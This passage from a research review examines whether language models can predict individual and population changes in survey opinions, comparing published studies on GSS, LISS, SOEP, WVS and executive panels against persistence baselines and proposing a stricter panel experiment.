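The rewritten interview study is harder to reconcile with Ahn and colleagues' results. Given both the interview and the survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 made predictions that correlated with people's GSS answers at 0.74 on ordered scales and 0.82 on yes-or-no questions, after a correction for noise. Squaring these correlations suggests that the model recovered 55% and 67% of the stable differences between people, compared with a tenth in Twin-2K-500.

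Part of the gap comes from the method. Park and colleagues estimated correlations between the opinions that might underlie people's choices, and such estimates tend to be higher than correlations between the answers themselves. But most of the gap probably comes from the questions and the information supplied to the models. Many of the retested Twin-2K-500 questions came from experiments on how people make decisions, and a personality test or a list of past purchases may have little bearing on those. The GSS asks about facts as well as opinions, and its questions often overlap in subject, so a model that receives someone's other answers has a lot of relevant information.

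In each interview, the participant stated or implied the answers to 70% of the GSS questions about facts and behaviour, but to only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, and stated outright the answers to just 1% of the attitude questions. For example, one man said he had been on disability benefits for 17 years, which implied that he had no supervisor at work. To predict views on the death penalty, the model had to reason from remarks such as a participant calling themselves very liberal. On the attitude questions, simulations built from survey answers did better than those built from interviews.

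For a values backtest, the GSS result is probably the better guide to what a model can infer, since its questions are closer to those of interest and the model is more recent. It comes from a single study, and three of its authors have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, although they collected the data beforehand. The result also concerns people's current answers, so the model could succeed without predicting any change in views, for example by learning that someone who supports gun control and legal marijuana is likely to accept same-sex relations.

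Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tried to improve predictions by rewriting the survey histories of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 as three-part profiles covering their background, decision-making and values. Compared with the raw history, the profiles raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on one small OpenAI model and 1.2 on another. The gains came largely from 40 questions about whether people would buy a product at a given price. When all 17 tasks counted equally, only the second model's gain remained statistically significant.

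The same three researchers studied the purchase questions in more detail in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026). Their procedure used answers from 20 people about 20 products to identify the useful parts of a survey history. It selected two themes, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, which drew on only seven of each person's past answers. For 30 new people and 20 new products, replacing the full history with these themes and a rule for applying them raised prediction accuracy from 57% to 62% in one wave and from 56% to 63% in the next. For comparison, people gave the same answer twice 85% of the time, and random guessing would be right half the time.

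This suggests that a backtest should try supplying only a few relevant answers, as well as the complete record. But both papers measured improvement over the raw history, and a model could achieve that by better predicting which products most people would buy. Neither gain is large enough to match people's own consistency.

### False change in simulated panels

All of these studies compared one simulated answer with a person's real one. A simulated panel needs at least two answers from each simulated respondent. If the model's choices are partly random, those answers can differ even when nothing about the respondent has changed.

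Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured how often this happens. Their human data came from an American panel whose members rated 14 political statements on seven-point scales. Most rated them again ten days later. The researchers described each respondent to a model by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They then drew two independent answers from the model for each statement and counted how often the two fell on opposite sides of the midpoint.

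| Respondents | Answers that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|
| People, ten days apart | 8.1% |
| Simulations using existing methods (Qwen3.8-27B) | 14.9–18.1% |
| Simulations using Bang and colleagues' method (Qwen3.8-27B) | 7.4% |

If 500 people answered one such question twice, about 40 would cross the midpoint, but a simulation using the existing methods would show 75 to 90 crossing. Most of the human crossings are probably noise as well, since the two answers are only ten days apart. A researcher who treated the simulated crossings as changes of opinion would be reporting random variation in the model's answers.

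The instability is partly a side effect of attempts to stop simulated respondents from following their party too closely. Across the models and surveys that Bang and colleagues tested, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. To correct this, researchers often raise the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, or add a life story or an instruction to avoid stereotypes. These changes weaken the link between party and opinion, but on Qwen they did so largely by making each simulated person less consistent.

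Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting differences from their party. They randomly drew a level of political engagement, a set of value priorities and some departures from the party line, then kept them fixed. They also "sharpened" the model's probabilities, making likely answers more likely. If a simulated respondent has a 60% chance of saying yes and a 40% chance of no, two independent answers will differ 48% of the time. With the amount of sharpening the researchers chose, the chance of a yes rises to about 94%, and the two answers differ only 12% of the time.

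The method produces a realistic amount of switching on Qwen, but it can't predict which people will switch. The lasting differences are random and unrelated to the real respondent's answers, so a Republican who supports climate regulation may have a simulated counterpart who opposes it. Bang and colleagues say they did not try to match individuals or to model real changes of opinion.

The right amount of sharpening also depends on the model. On Gemma, the same settings reduced switching to 0.4%, far below the human rate, and most of the existing methods also produced fewer switches than people made. Claude Opus 5.5 was also too consistent in the interview study. When Park and colleagues ran its simulations of 200 people twice, the simulations gave the same GSS answer about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the people themselves. A simulated panel can therefore show far too much change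 or far too little, depending on the model and its settings.

### What this implies for forecasts over years

A forecaster can avoid most false change by starting from the person's real earlier answer and asking the model for the probability of each later answer. If the forecaster instead simulates one answer for 2010 and another for 2014, the difference between them includes the randomness of both draws. Under the null test described earlier, a forecast for a later date should count as a prediction that opinions will change only if it shows more movement than appears between two runs with the same date and information.

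Consistency alone is not evidence of skill. A program that gave every respondent the item mean would be perfectly consistent, and so would a persistence forecast. Bang and colleagues' Gemma simulations are a less extreme example. They rarely switched sides but linked opinions on separate issues too closely.

A model that mainly tracks item means may forecast the trend in support for same-sex marriage, but not which opponents will come to support it. Even with demographic facts, it would give nearly the same forecast for two opponents of the same age, party and religion. Telling them apart requires the person-by-item signal, which models in Twin-2K-500 mostly missed.

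The weeks-long tests also suggest roughly how large a years-long test would have to be. In the earlier illustration with two early waves and one late one, predicting durable change perfectly reduced the squared error from 0.60 to 0.55. Suppose a model could predict a tenth of that change, the same share it recovered of people's existing question-specific views. Its skill would then be about 0.8%, and researchers would need around 3,700 people to detect it on a single question. If it could predict a quarter, the share it recovered on the policy items, they would need about 1,500. Both figures may be too low, because they assume that future changes are as easy to infer from someone's record as the opinions they already hold.

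## Tests over years: predicting a person's later survey answers

Researchers could use panels that run for years to test whether a model can predict who will change, but they have mostly used these panels for other purposes. The closest attempt is the Dutch test by Jia and colleagues, in which a model predicts each person's answers from 2023 onwards using their earlier record. The test leaves out the one earlier answer that would show whether the person had changed.

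### Predicting later answers from an earlier record

LISS regularly repeats a set of core questionnaires on subjects such as politics, religion, health, work and personality, and also runs one-off surveys on single topics. In one task, the model had to predict people's core answers from 2023 using their one-off answers from before that year. In the other, it had to predict one-off answers from 2023 and 2024 using the most recent core answers from before 2023.

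For each task, Jia and colleagues chose a sample that matched the eligible panel members in its mix of age, gender and household type. Within each group, they took the people who had answered the most questions. The results therefore describe the panel's most dedicated members, who may also be more consistent than average.

The researchers tested three models with four descriptions of each person. One contained only background facts, and the other three added a profile of up to 1,500 words, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the person's past answers. Two of these three also included some of the past answers, selected because their questions shared words with the target questions or were close to them in meaning. The table shows how often each model exactly matched a person's core answers.

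| Information about the person | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | – | – |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background facts and profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus past answers with similar wording | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
| The same, plus past answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Personal information raised GPT-5.4's score by at most 5.3 percentage points. The model predicted about 266 core answers per person, so it matched roughly 14 more of them with this information than without it. Background facts alone accounted for about eight of the 14. On the one-off surveys, the best description raised GPT-5.4's score from 44.5% to 45.5%, which is less than one extra answer per person.

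The models were better at reproducing how the whole sample divided between the options. The distance between GPT-5.4's predicted distribution and the real one fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.306 with the best description, where 0 means the two are identical. Part of this improvement is easy to achieve, because a model that answers the same question 500 times with no information about anyone will tend to repeat one answer, and almost any facts that differ between people will spread its answers out.

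Politics and values was one of the subjects where the predicted distributions were closest to the real ones. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because such views tend to be stable and can be inferred from earlier answers on related subjects. If so, the model does best on the questions where there is the least change to forecast.

They also checked whether the simulated respondents fell into the same groups as the real people. An algorithm sorted the real people into clusters with similar answers, then did the same with the simulated ones. They compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than chance. On the core questions, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and description scored 0.011 or less. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 with similarly worded past answers, which scored 0.133, but that estimate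 is imprecise.

Some settings reached 0.6 to 0.7 when the algorithm used only the questions on family and household, where the groups probably follow from facts such as whether someone has children. The paper reports inconsistent figures for the one-off surveys. Its main results range from 0.04 to 0.32, but its appendix describes most values as below about 0.035. By either set of figures, the models mostly failed to reproduce how real people's answers relate to one another.

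### The earlier answer that the model never received

Suppose a woman answered a core question on immigration in 2022 and again in 2023. In the core task, the model has to predict her 2023 answer without seeing her 2022 answer. In the other task, LISS has asked the target question only once, so no earlier answer exists. The model therefore has to infer the person's existing opinion in both tasks.

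The study has no persistence forecast either. Its only baseline is GPT-5.4 with no information about the person. Jia and colleagues' reason for leaving out the majority answer doesn't apply to persistence, which requires only people's earlier answers. LISS holds those answers, and the researchers used the most recent core answers as inputs for the one-off task.

Leaving out the earlier answer suits the study's purpose, which was to find out when simulated respondents could help researchers design surveys and try out new questions. But it makes 53.6% hard to interpret as a forecast. In the American interview study, people repeated 79.5% of their GSS answers after two weeks. Dutch answers a year or more apart would probably match less often, but predicting that each person would repeat their earlier answer would probably still beat 53.6%. If so, many of the model's errors were on answers that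 people had repeated, and reflect a failure to infer existing views rather than to foresee change.

The 2023 dividing line also limits only what goes into the prompt. The models may have trained on text from later years, so the line protects against leakage less than its date suggests.

### Targets from the same year as the inputs

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the German SOEP. They mention repeated observations of the same people as an advantage of panel data, but took all their questions from the 2023 wave. The answers to be predicted are therefore no later than the inputs, so the study tests how well a model can fill in one part of a person's record from another.

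The researchers set aside 38 demographic questions that every simulated respondent would receive. They then split the remaining 911 at random, using 728 to describe people and 183 to test the predictions. The test covered 500 people and three downloadable models, with 60 combinations of model, amount of information, format and reasoning mode. The accuracy score gives partial credit, so predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The researchers also correlated predictions with real answers for each question with an ordered or numerical scale, then averaged the correlations.

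| Model and information | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, no personal information | 65–66% | 0 |
| Qwen 3, demographic facts | 71.7% | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3, all available answers | 76.7% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, demographic facts | 74.8% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4, all available answers | 78.8% | 0.50 |

(The rows with personal information are for models that received the original questions and answers and reasoned before responding. The row without it is for a version that did not reason first.)

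Across all combinations, the highest accuracy was 78.8% and the highest correlation was 0.59, but they came from different models. The correlation is about three times the 0.2 found in the mega-study with the Twin-2K-500 pool, and it shows that the models picked up real differences between people.

Most of those differences had little to do with values. Only seven of the 183 test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality, while more than half concerned migration, housing or work. The questions were also split at random, which puts related questions on both sides of the split. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but a model given several facts about someone's home can still infer others. A correlation of 0.59 on such questions is therefore a poor guide to how well the models would predict opinions on immigration or gender roles, even for the same year.

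The study is more useful as a guide to presenting a panel record. Supplying the original questions and answers instead of a written summary raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.2 for Ministral 3, but by less than one point for Qwen 3. In one example, a woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about becoming annoyed when others take attention away from her. The summary included only that she does not react with annoyance. If she later moved up to the next option, a forecaster working from the summary might not recognize the change.

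More information also helped, and randomly chosen questions worked as well as questions chosen for how much people's answers varied. In the study of purchases, by contrast, a few relevant answers worked better than a full history.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes a test on COVID-Dynamic, which surveyed Americans in 16 waves between April 2020 and January 2021. The main sample was 1,177 people who completed at least eight waves. The researchers compared each simulated respondent with the real person using accuracy and correlations. They also tested whether predictions improved when the model received the survey date, the state of the pandemic and current news.

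These scores can be high even if the model misses every change, and adding the news could improve them just by revealing the general trend. The dataset would suit a stricter analysis because it includes questions about the pandemic and the protests of 2020, but ten months is short for the kind of change the proposal is about.

### Filling gaps in a survey

An older line of work trains models on the survey data themselves. Kim and Lee, whose paper first appeared in 2023, wanted to predict answers that the GSS had never collected. They call their method fine-tuning in a broad sense, but they leave the language model, Alpaca-7B, unchanged and use it to convert the wording of each question into a list of numbers. A smaller network learns similar lists for each respondent and each survey year, then combines all three to estimate the probability that the person gave a positive answer, such as "agree"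 or "yes".

The current version covers 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, with every answer reduced to two categories. The researchers hid some answers and scored the network's predictions of them by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen positive answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Hidden answers | AUC of Kim and Lee's model | AUC of matrix factorization |
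|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| All answers to a question in a given year | 0.862 | 0.807 |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | – |

Matrix factorization, a standard method that fills gaps by finding patterns across people and questions, did almost as well as the language model when only individual answers were missing. The language model had a larger advantage when a question was missing for a whole year.

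Some of those missing years came after the last year for which the model had answers to the question. Kim and Lee call predicting answers in these later years forecasting, and the AUC was 0.852. But they used the GSS as a repeated cross-section, so they had no earlier interview with the people whose answers they predicted. The model's information about each person came from their other answers in the same interview, so the test did not measure whether it could predict changes in a person's views.

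They also checked how much the score depended on the individual by shuffling the learned descriptions between respondents, which lowered the AUC for missing years from 0.857 to 0.720. Even with the wrong person's description, the model kept about three fifths of its advantage over random guessing, presumably because it could still tell popular positions from unpopular ones. Shuffling the survey years lowered the AUC only to 0.849. That may understate the importance of time, since each respondent belongs to a single year and their description could already contain information about it.

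The two-page conference abstract *Semantic Embedding and Synthetic Augmentation for Longitudinal Survey Prediction* (Rezvani, Hyk and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to a real panel of about 2,200 Americans, who answered questions related to vaccination in 15 waves between 2016 and 2024. The researchers trained the network with and without a language model's representation of the questions.

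With 10% of answers missing at random, the language model made almost no difference, raising the AUC from 0.913 to 0.918. When the same share was missing because some questions weren't asked in entire waves, it raised the AUC from 0.650 to 0.851. The survey had moved from seasonal flu to COVID-19, and the wording of the questions helped the network relate new ones to older ones. The benefit nearly disappeared when 90% of the data was missing.

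This helps anyone working with a long panel, because questionnaires change. But filling a gap is easier than forecasting. If a man said he refused a flu vaccine in both 2018 and 2020, his missing answer from 2019 is almost certainly the same, and a network trained on all the waves can use both the earlier and the later answer. Rezvani and colleagues describe no test that hides all answers after a certain date. In such a test their method would have to forecast, and its results could be compared with a persistence forecast based on the same people's earlier answers.

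### A forecast beside the previous answer

The clearest example of the missing comparison comes from business. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) simulated chief financial officers who had taken part in a quarterly American survey between 2002 and 2025. GPT-5.4 predicted how optimistic each had been about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. It received facts about the company and up to 12 of the person's answers from the previous three years, and it could search the web for information from before the survey date.

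To check whether the model was just repeating each person's previous answer, the researchers took 1,980 responses from people who had also answered in the previous quarter. They fitted a regression that predicted the new answer from both the model's forecast and the previous answer. They repeated the regression after removing the average for each company, for each quarter, or for both.

| Averages removed | Weight on the model's forecast | Weight on the previous answer |
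|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Company | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Quarter | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Company and quarter | 0.29 | 0.17 |

When two executives had given the same answer last quarter but the model's forecast was 10 points higher for one of them, that person's new answer was about five points higher on average. The weight on the forecast stayed statistically significant in all four versions, so the model did more than copy the latest answer. The result also held after removing each quarter's average, so the forecasts did not depend only on swings in optimism that all the executives shared.

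The result is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. The model received up to 12 earlier answers and their average, while the regression controlled for just one earlier answer, so a shrunk average of those answers might have received much of the same weight. Removing company averages also biases the weight on the previous answer downward, because each average includes later answers as well as earlier ones and there are only a few answers from each company.

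The weights also don't show which forecast was closer to the truth. Graham and colleagues did not compare the model's errors with those of persistence in this analysis. A forecast can also contain useful information while being consistently too low. GPT-5.4's forecasts averaged 56.6, compared with 60.1 for the real answers.

The person's earlier answers accounted for most of the model's success. In a sample of 3,594 responses, forecasts based on the company profile and web search explained about 10% of the variation in answers. Forecasts based only on the person's earlier answers explained 31%, and forecasts based on all the information explained 38%.

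Optimism about the economy should also be easier to forecast than moral opinion, because it rises and falls with public news that the model could search for. News stories would rarely reveal that a particular person is about to change their mind about abortion. Even within this survey, the model did worse on a more specific question, which asked executives to predict their own company's revenue growth. For executives who answered in consecutive quarters, the model's forecasts added no statistically significant information beyond their previous answers.

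### What a search did and did not find

A brief search of preprints found no study that scores a language model on predicting changes in the same person's moral or political answers between waves. Jia and colleagues compared their work with related studies on 15 features, including whether a study used a real panel and whether it tested predictions on later answers from the same people. They found no earlier study with all 15. Their list does not include whether a study predicted change or whether it beat persistence, the assumption that answers stay the same.

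Another search for machine-learning forecasts of who will switch their attitude or vote in the ANES or in British panels also found none. The nearest result was *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a collection of tests for machine-learning methods, one of which uses ANES questionnaires to predict whether someone will vote in a presidential election. The method trains on people from some parts of the country and predicts for people elsewhere. This tests whether patterns carry over between regions, but does not predict whether anyone will change party or opinion.

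That search did not cover journals, where political scientists would probably publish such forecasts, or any work on New Zealand panels. Statistical forecasts of individual switching may therefore exist, and they are simple to make, as the GSS marijuana example showed.

### The missing experiment

The Dutch panel would suit a direct test, because many of its members have been answering the same questions for over a decade.

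1. Choose four early waves, such as 2008 to 2011, and four late ones, such as 2020 to 2023. From the early questionnaires, select groups of related questions on politics, religion, immigration and gender roles, using a rule fixed before anyone examines the later answers.
2. Divide the people who answered in both periods into two halves at random, keeping members of the same household together. Use one half to fit the statistical forecasts and the other to score all the forecasts.
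3. Give the language model each person's answers from the early waves, including those to the target questions, in their original wording. Add background facts as they stood in 2011, and nothing recorded later.
4. Ask the model for the probability of each possible answer in the late waves. Ask separately for the probabilities if the person were interviewed again a month after the last early wave. If the two forecasts are the same, the model is correcting for noise in the early answers and isn't predicting change.
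5. Calculate the reference forecasts: the item mean, persistence, the shrunk average of the early answers, and a regression. Fit the regression to the early and late answers of the first half of the sample, so that it includes any trends among young people, churchgoers or other groups.
6. As the target, take the average of each person's late answers and subtract the average for everyone in the scoring half. Do the same with each forecast, using its own average. Score the shift in the population separately.
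7. Calculate the model's skill against the most accurate reference. Then check whether adding its forecast to the regression reduces the error for people not used in the fitting, and whether the benefit disappears when the researchers shuffle forecasts among people with the same early answers.

Forecasting a person's later position in step 6 also tests the forecast of change, because everyone's early answers are known. Any error in the predicted position is equally an error in predicting how far the person has moved.

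To illustrate the scoring, suppose a woman's early answers to a five-point question about immigration average 2.0, when the sample averages 3.0. Her late answers average 2.75, when the sample averages 3.25. Her average has risen by 0.75 points, but the sample's has risen by 0.25, so she has moved from 1.0 below the sample average to 0.5 below it.

| Forecast | Predicted position relative to average | Squared error |
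|---|---|---|
| Persistence | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| Shrunk average of four early answers | −0.86 | 0.13 |
| Language model (invented) | −0.60 | 0.01 |

The shrunk average assumes a correlation of 0.6 between answers from different waves, as in the earlier illustration. It predicts part of her move from regression to the mean alone. Only the improvement from 0.13 to 0.01 counts in the model's favor, and only if the model makes similar improvements across many people.

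Assuming the same amount of durable change as before, testing a model that predicted a tenth of that change would require about 1,500 people in the scoring half if there were four early waves and four late ones, compared with 3,700 in the design with two early waves and one late wave. With four waves on each side, testing a model that predicted a quarter of the change would require about 600. Researchers would first have to count how many people answered in both periods, since many will have left the panel. Those who stayed for 15 years may also have changed less than those who left.

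Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Jia and colleagues spent about $3,000 on commercial models for their entire study. If the LISS access terms ruled out commercial models, researchers could run downloadable ones on a single graphics processor, as Kinzinger and Hartmann did under SOEP's licence.

The regression in step 5 makes the test hard, because a model could have some ability to predict change and still do worse than a regression fitted to other people's later answers. A second run could avoid this problem by using the latest four waves as inputs and registering forecasts for future waves. The first new wave would show only whether the forecasts were better than the simple ones over a year. Researchers would need several more waves to find out whether the changes had lasted.

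## Tests over decades: forecasts of whole populations, and how well people forecast

Researchers have tested language models on changes in opinion over ten years or more, but only for whole populations. These tests don't need a panel, because survey organizations publish the percentages for each year. They also cover the kind of long interval the proposal is about. But a model can do well on them without being able to predict how any one person's values will change.

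### American opinion from 2010 to 2024

In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) used the GSS as a repeated cross-section and asked language models to continue its trends. For each question, the model received the percentage of Americans who gave the more liberal answer in past years, such as the share who wanted marijuana to be legal. In the longest test, these figures stopped at 2010 and the model predicted the percentage for 2024. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model whose training text ended in September 2021.

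Across 16 questions, the model's forecasts missed by an average of 6.4 percentage points. A persistence forecast, which here repeats the population's 2010 figure, missed by 9.2 points, so the model's error was about 30% smaller.

On 14 of the 16 questions, the model predicted a change of only two or three points from the 2010 figure. That was usually enough to beat persistence, because opinion moved at least that far in the same direction on most questions. On the other two, the model predicted that support for more health spending would rise by 20 points and support for legal marijuana by 12. These two questions account for almost half of its total advantage over persistence.

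Ghenis also reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 of the 16 questions, but two are listed as wrong in the detailed results. On the death penalty, the model predicted that opposition would fall from 32% to 30%, but it rose to 40%. The other question measured the share of people calling themselves liberal, which was 29% in both years, so there was no direction to predict. That leaves 14 correct out of 15. Predicting a rise every time would have been right on 13 of those 15, because American opinion moved in a liberal direction on nearly all of these questions. Adding eight points to every 2010 figure would have given an average error of 6.1, slightly better than the model, although nobody in 2010 could have known to add eight.

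The result is harder to interpret because the model's training text covered about 11 of the 14 years it was forecasting, so it may have included the GSS results up to 2018. Ghenis also gives the 2018 figure for five of the 16 questions, so readers can check whether those forecasts reflect it.

| Liberal answer | 2010 | 2018 | Model's forecast for 2024 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow abortion for any reason | 44% | 50% | 46% | 60% |
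| Too little spending on racial issues | 34% | 56% | 37% | 51% |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32% | 37% | 30% | 40% |
| Premarital sex not wrong at all | 53% | 62% | 56% | 65% |
| Require gun permits | 74% | 72% | 72% | 70% |

On these questions the model missed by an average of 9.8 points, while repeating the 2018 figures would have missed by 4.6. So the model seems to have used little or no information from the later surveys here. The large rise it predicted for marijuana may be an exception, since journalists wrote a lot about that trend before 2021. This test can't show whether the model recalled the rise or predicted it from the earlier figures.

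The methods section of the preprint lists three stronger statistical baselines: a straight line fitted to past results and two standard time-series methods, ARIMA and Holt's exponential smoothing. But the results compare the model only with persistence. This omission matters because many of these opinions had been moving in one direction for decades, so a straight line might have predicted them well. The methods section also lists the question on same-sex relations, but the results of the 14-year test don't include it.

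### The 2024 survey as a cleaner test

Ghenis ran a shorter test that avoided leakage by asking GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, to forecast results from the 2024 GSS, which began interviewing in April of that year. For the main question, the model received six earlier figures for the share of Americans who said same-sex relations were not wrong at all, rising from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. It forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance that the result would fall between 66% and 72%. The actual figure was 54.7%.

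| Forecast for 2024 | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14.3 points |
| Persistence from 2021 | 62% | 7.3 points |
| Straight line through the six figures | 61% | 5.9 points |

GPT-4o's error was about twice that of persistence. The straight-line forecast is not in the preprint but is easy to calculate from the figures in the prompt. It did slightly better than persistence because support had grown slowly in the early years. GPT-4o predicted a rise of seven points in three years, faster than the average rate since 2010. The prompt also left out the 2022 figure of 61%, which would have suggested that the rise had stopped.

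The only other detailed forecast in this test was for marijuana, where GPT-4o predicted 73% support and the result was 68.5%, again below its 90% range. Two questions are too few to judge a model, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading one. But a newer model may have seen the 2024 results in training, so an equally clean test would need a later survey.

The fall in acceptance of same-sex relations was not part of a general conservative turn, since support for abortion for any reason rose from 56% to 60% between 2021 and 2024. A forecaster who assumed that all liberal opinions move together would have been wrong about one of the two. Some of the fall in acceptance may come from the GSS's changing mix of interviews and web questionnaires. If so, GPT-4o's error is partly due to how the survey measured opinion.

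GPT-4o also made forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. To set the ranges around them, Ghenis first checked the model's forecasts for 2024 on 17 questions. Ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained only 59%, so Ghenis widened them by 21%. He chose that adjustment using the same 2024 results, so it has not been independently tested. After the adjustment, one range for marijuana support in 2050 ran from 57% to 103%. The 2030 forecast for same-sex relations is 66%, with a range of 57% to 75%. The whole range is above the 2024 figure, so acceptance would have to recover for the 2030 result to fall within it.

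### How countries' values have moved

Every few years, the World Values Survey (WVS) puts the same questions to new samples of people in many countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used the survey to test whether four recent models could reproduce how values in 40 countries had changed between about 1999 and 2023. The four were Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For each country and survey year, each model estimated the share of people who would choose each answer to ten questions.

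This was a test of recall, because all the surveys were done before the models were trained. The models also didn't receive the earlier figures, which a forecaster would normally have. The results still help in judging backtests, because they show how much of the past a model can reconstruct when its training data may describe the outcome.

Daryani and colleagues placed the answers on a two-dimensional map often used with this survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on tolerance, participation and quality of life. When asked about a country with no date given, the models placed that country an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

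The models were worse at reproducing change. The researchers compared the direction each model moved a country with the direction the country actually moved, using a score of 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Each model's median score was between 0.71 and 0.89. But most countries had moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could score well by moving every country that way.

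The models also tended to misjudge how far countries moved. In the ten countries with the clearest direction of change, they typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement. Four of the 40 countries barely changed, moving a median of 0.097 units, but the models produced median movements of 0.113 to 0.170 for them. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with the models applying a similar trend everywhere.

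Daryani and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the models had predicted when each country changed. Suppose a country became more secular between 2005 and 2012, then moved the same distance towards self-expression between 2012 and 2017. A model that predicts the same diagonal move for both periods gets the overall direction right but scores only 0.71 for each period. Swapping its two predicted moves doesn't change its score, which shows that its forecast contains no information about timing. A model that predicted both moves correctly would score 1 in the right order and 0 after the swap.

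In the full sample, Gemini scored 0.12 higher with the movements in the right order than with them shuffled, and Claude scored 0.09 higher. The estimate for Claude was only just distinguishable from zero, and those for GPT-5.5 and Qwen were not. The test is weak because most countries had only three surveys, and therefore only two movements to swap. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, the advantage was larger and GPT-5.5 also showed one, but Qwen did not. When the researchers left out countries with missing questions, only Gemini's advantage remained.

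Reversals were even harder for the models to get right. Six countries had clearly reversed direction, which gave 24 combinations of country and model. In seven of these, the model's estimates also turned sharply at the right time, but only four of the seven moved at least half as far as the country had. Models that had access to text about the past still missed most of its turning points, which makes GPT-4o's failure to foresee one in 2024 less surprising.

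### Forecasting groups from the previous survey

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast value change, using WVS data from China and the United States. They divided respondents by sex, age, education and income, which gave 28 Chinese groups and 23 American ones. The models had to predict each group's most common answer to a question. The researchers fine-tuned five models on the change between the first two of three surveys, then used answers from the second (2012 in China, 2011 in the United States) to predict those from the third (2018 and 2017).

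They compared three methods. The simplest, Vanilla, used a model without fine-tuning and gave it only the description of the group. The other two used fine-tuned models that also received the group's previous answer, and one added an assessment of how three relevant news events might have affected the group. The table shows the best results in each country on questions that appeared in all three surveys. The score combines exact matches with partial credit on ten-point scales.

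| Method | China (Qwen3-14B) | United States (GLM4-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Group description only | 59.8 | 54.1 |
| With previous answer, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 76.1 |
| With previous answer and events, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 80.2 |

The study has no persistence forecast, which would repeat the group's last answer. Although the improvements look large, every method that beat Vanilla had that answer in the prompt, and repeating it might have scored as well or better. A group's most common answer also changes slowly. If support for a policy falls from 70% to 55%, the most common answer to a yes-or-no question is still yes, so the persistence forecast is exactly right.

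The best results are not true forecasts, because the model received news events from the years between the two surveys, up to 2016 for the United States and 2017 for China. These events could help explain how values change, but someone forecasting from 2011 would not have known about them. The underlying models were also trained after the final surveys.

Some of the groups are tiny. The American group with the largest measured shift was young women with a middle level of education and a high income, who numbered 7 in 2011 and 18 in 2017. In a group of seven, two people answering differently can change which option is most common. The Chinese group with the largest shift had 217 members in the earlier survey and 129 in the later one, so chance is a less likely explanation for its shift.

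### A trend in which nobody changes

The "young" group in that study was aged 18 to 44 in both surveys, so its membership changed in the six years between the American surveys. People who had been 39 to 44 moved into the next group, and people who had been 12 to 17 took their place. If the newcomers held different opinions from the people they replaced, this cohort replacement could shift the group's answers, just as it can produce a national trend.

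Suppose people become adults at 20, live to 80, and never change their minds about a policy. Suppose also that each generation is the same size as the last and more favourable to the policy.

| Born | Share in favour | Adult in 2010? | Adult in 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–40 | 20% | Yes | No (dead) |
| 1941–50 | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 1951–60 | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 1961–70 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 1971–80 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
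| 1981–90 | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| 1991–2000 | 80% | No (too young) | Yes |
| **All adults in favour** | | **45%** | **55%** |

Support rises from 45% in 2010 to 55% in 2020. A model that forecasts 55% for 2020 is exactly right for the population as a whole and beats the persistence forecast of 45%, which assumes no change.

Now suppose a researcher uses the same model on a panel that interviewed these people in 2010 and again in 2020. Support among those alive at both dates is 50% throughout. If the model applies the national trend to them, it predicts that their support will rise to 60%, which means giving each original opponent a 20% chance of switching. Nobody switches, so the model's Brier score is 0.02, while persistence scores a perfect 0. The same assumption about the trend makes the model more accurate than persistence for the population but less accurate for every opponent in the panel.

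Real trends combine cohort replacement with change in individuals, and a forecast of the national percentage can't separate the two. Even without replacement, the forecast doesn't show which people will change.

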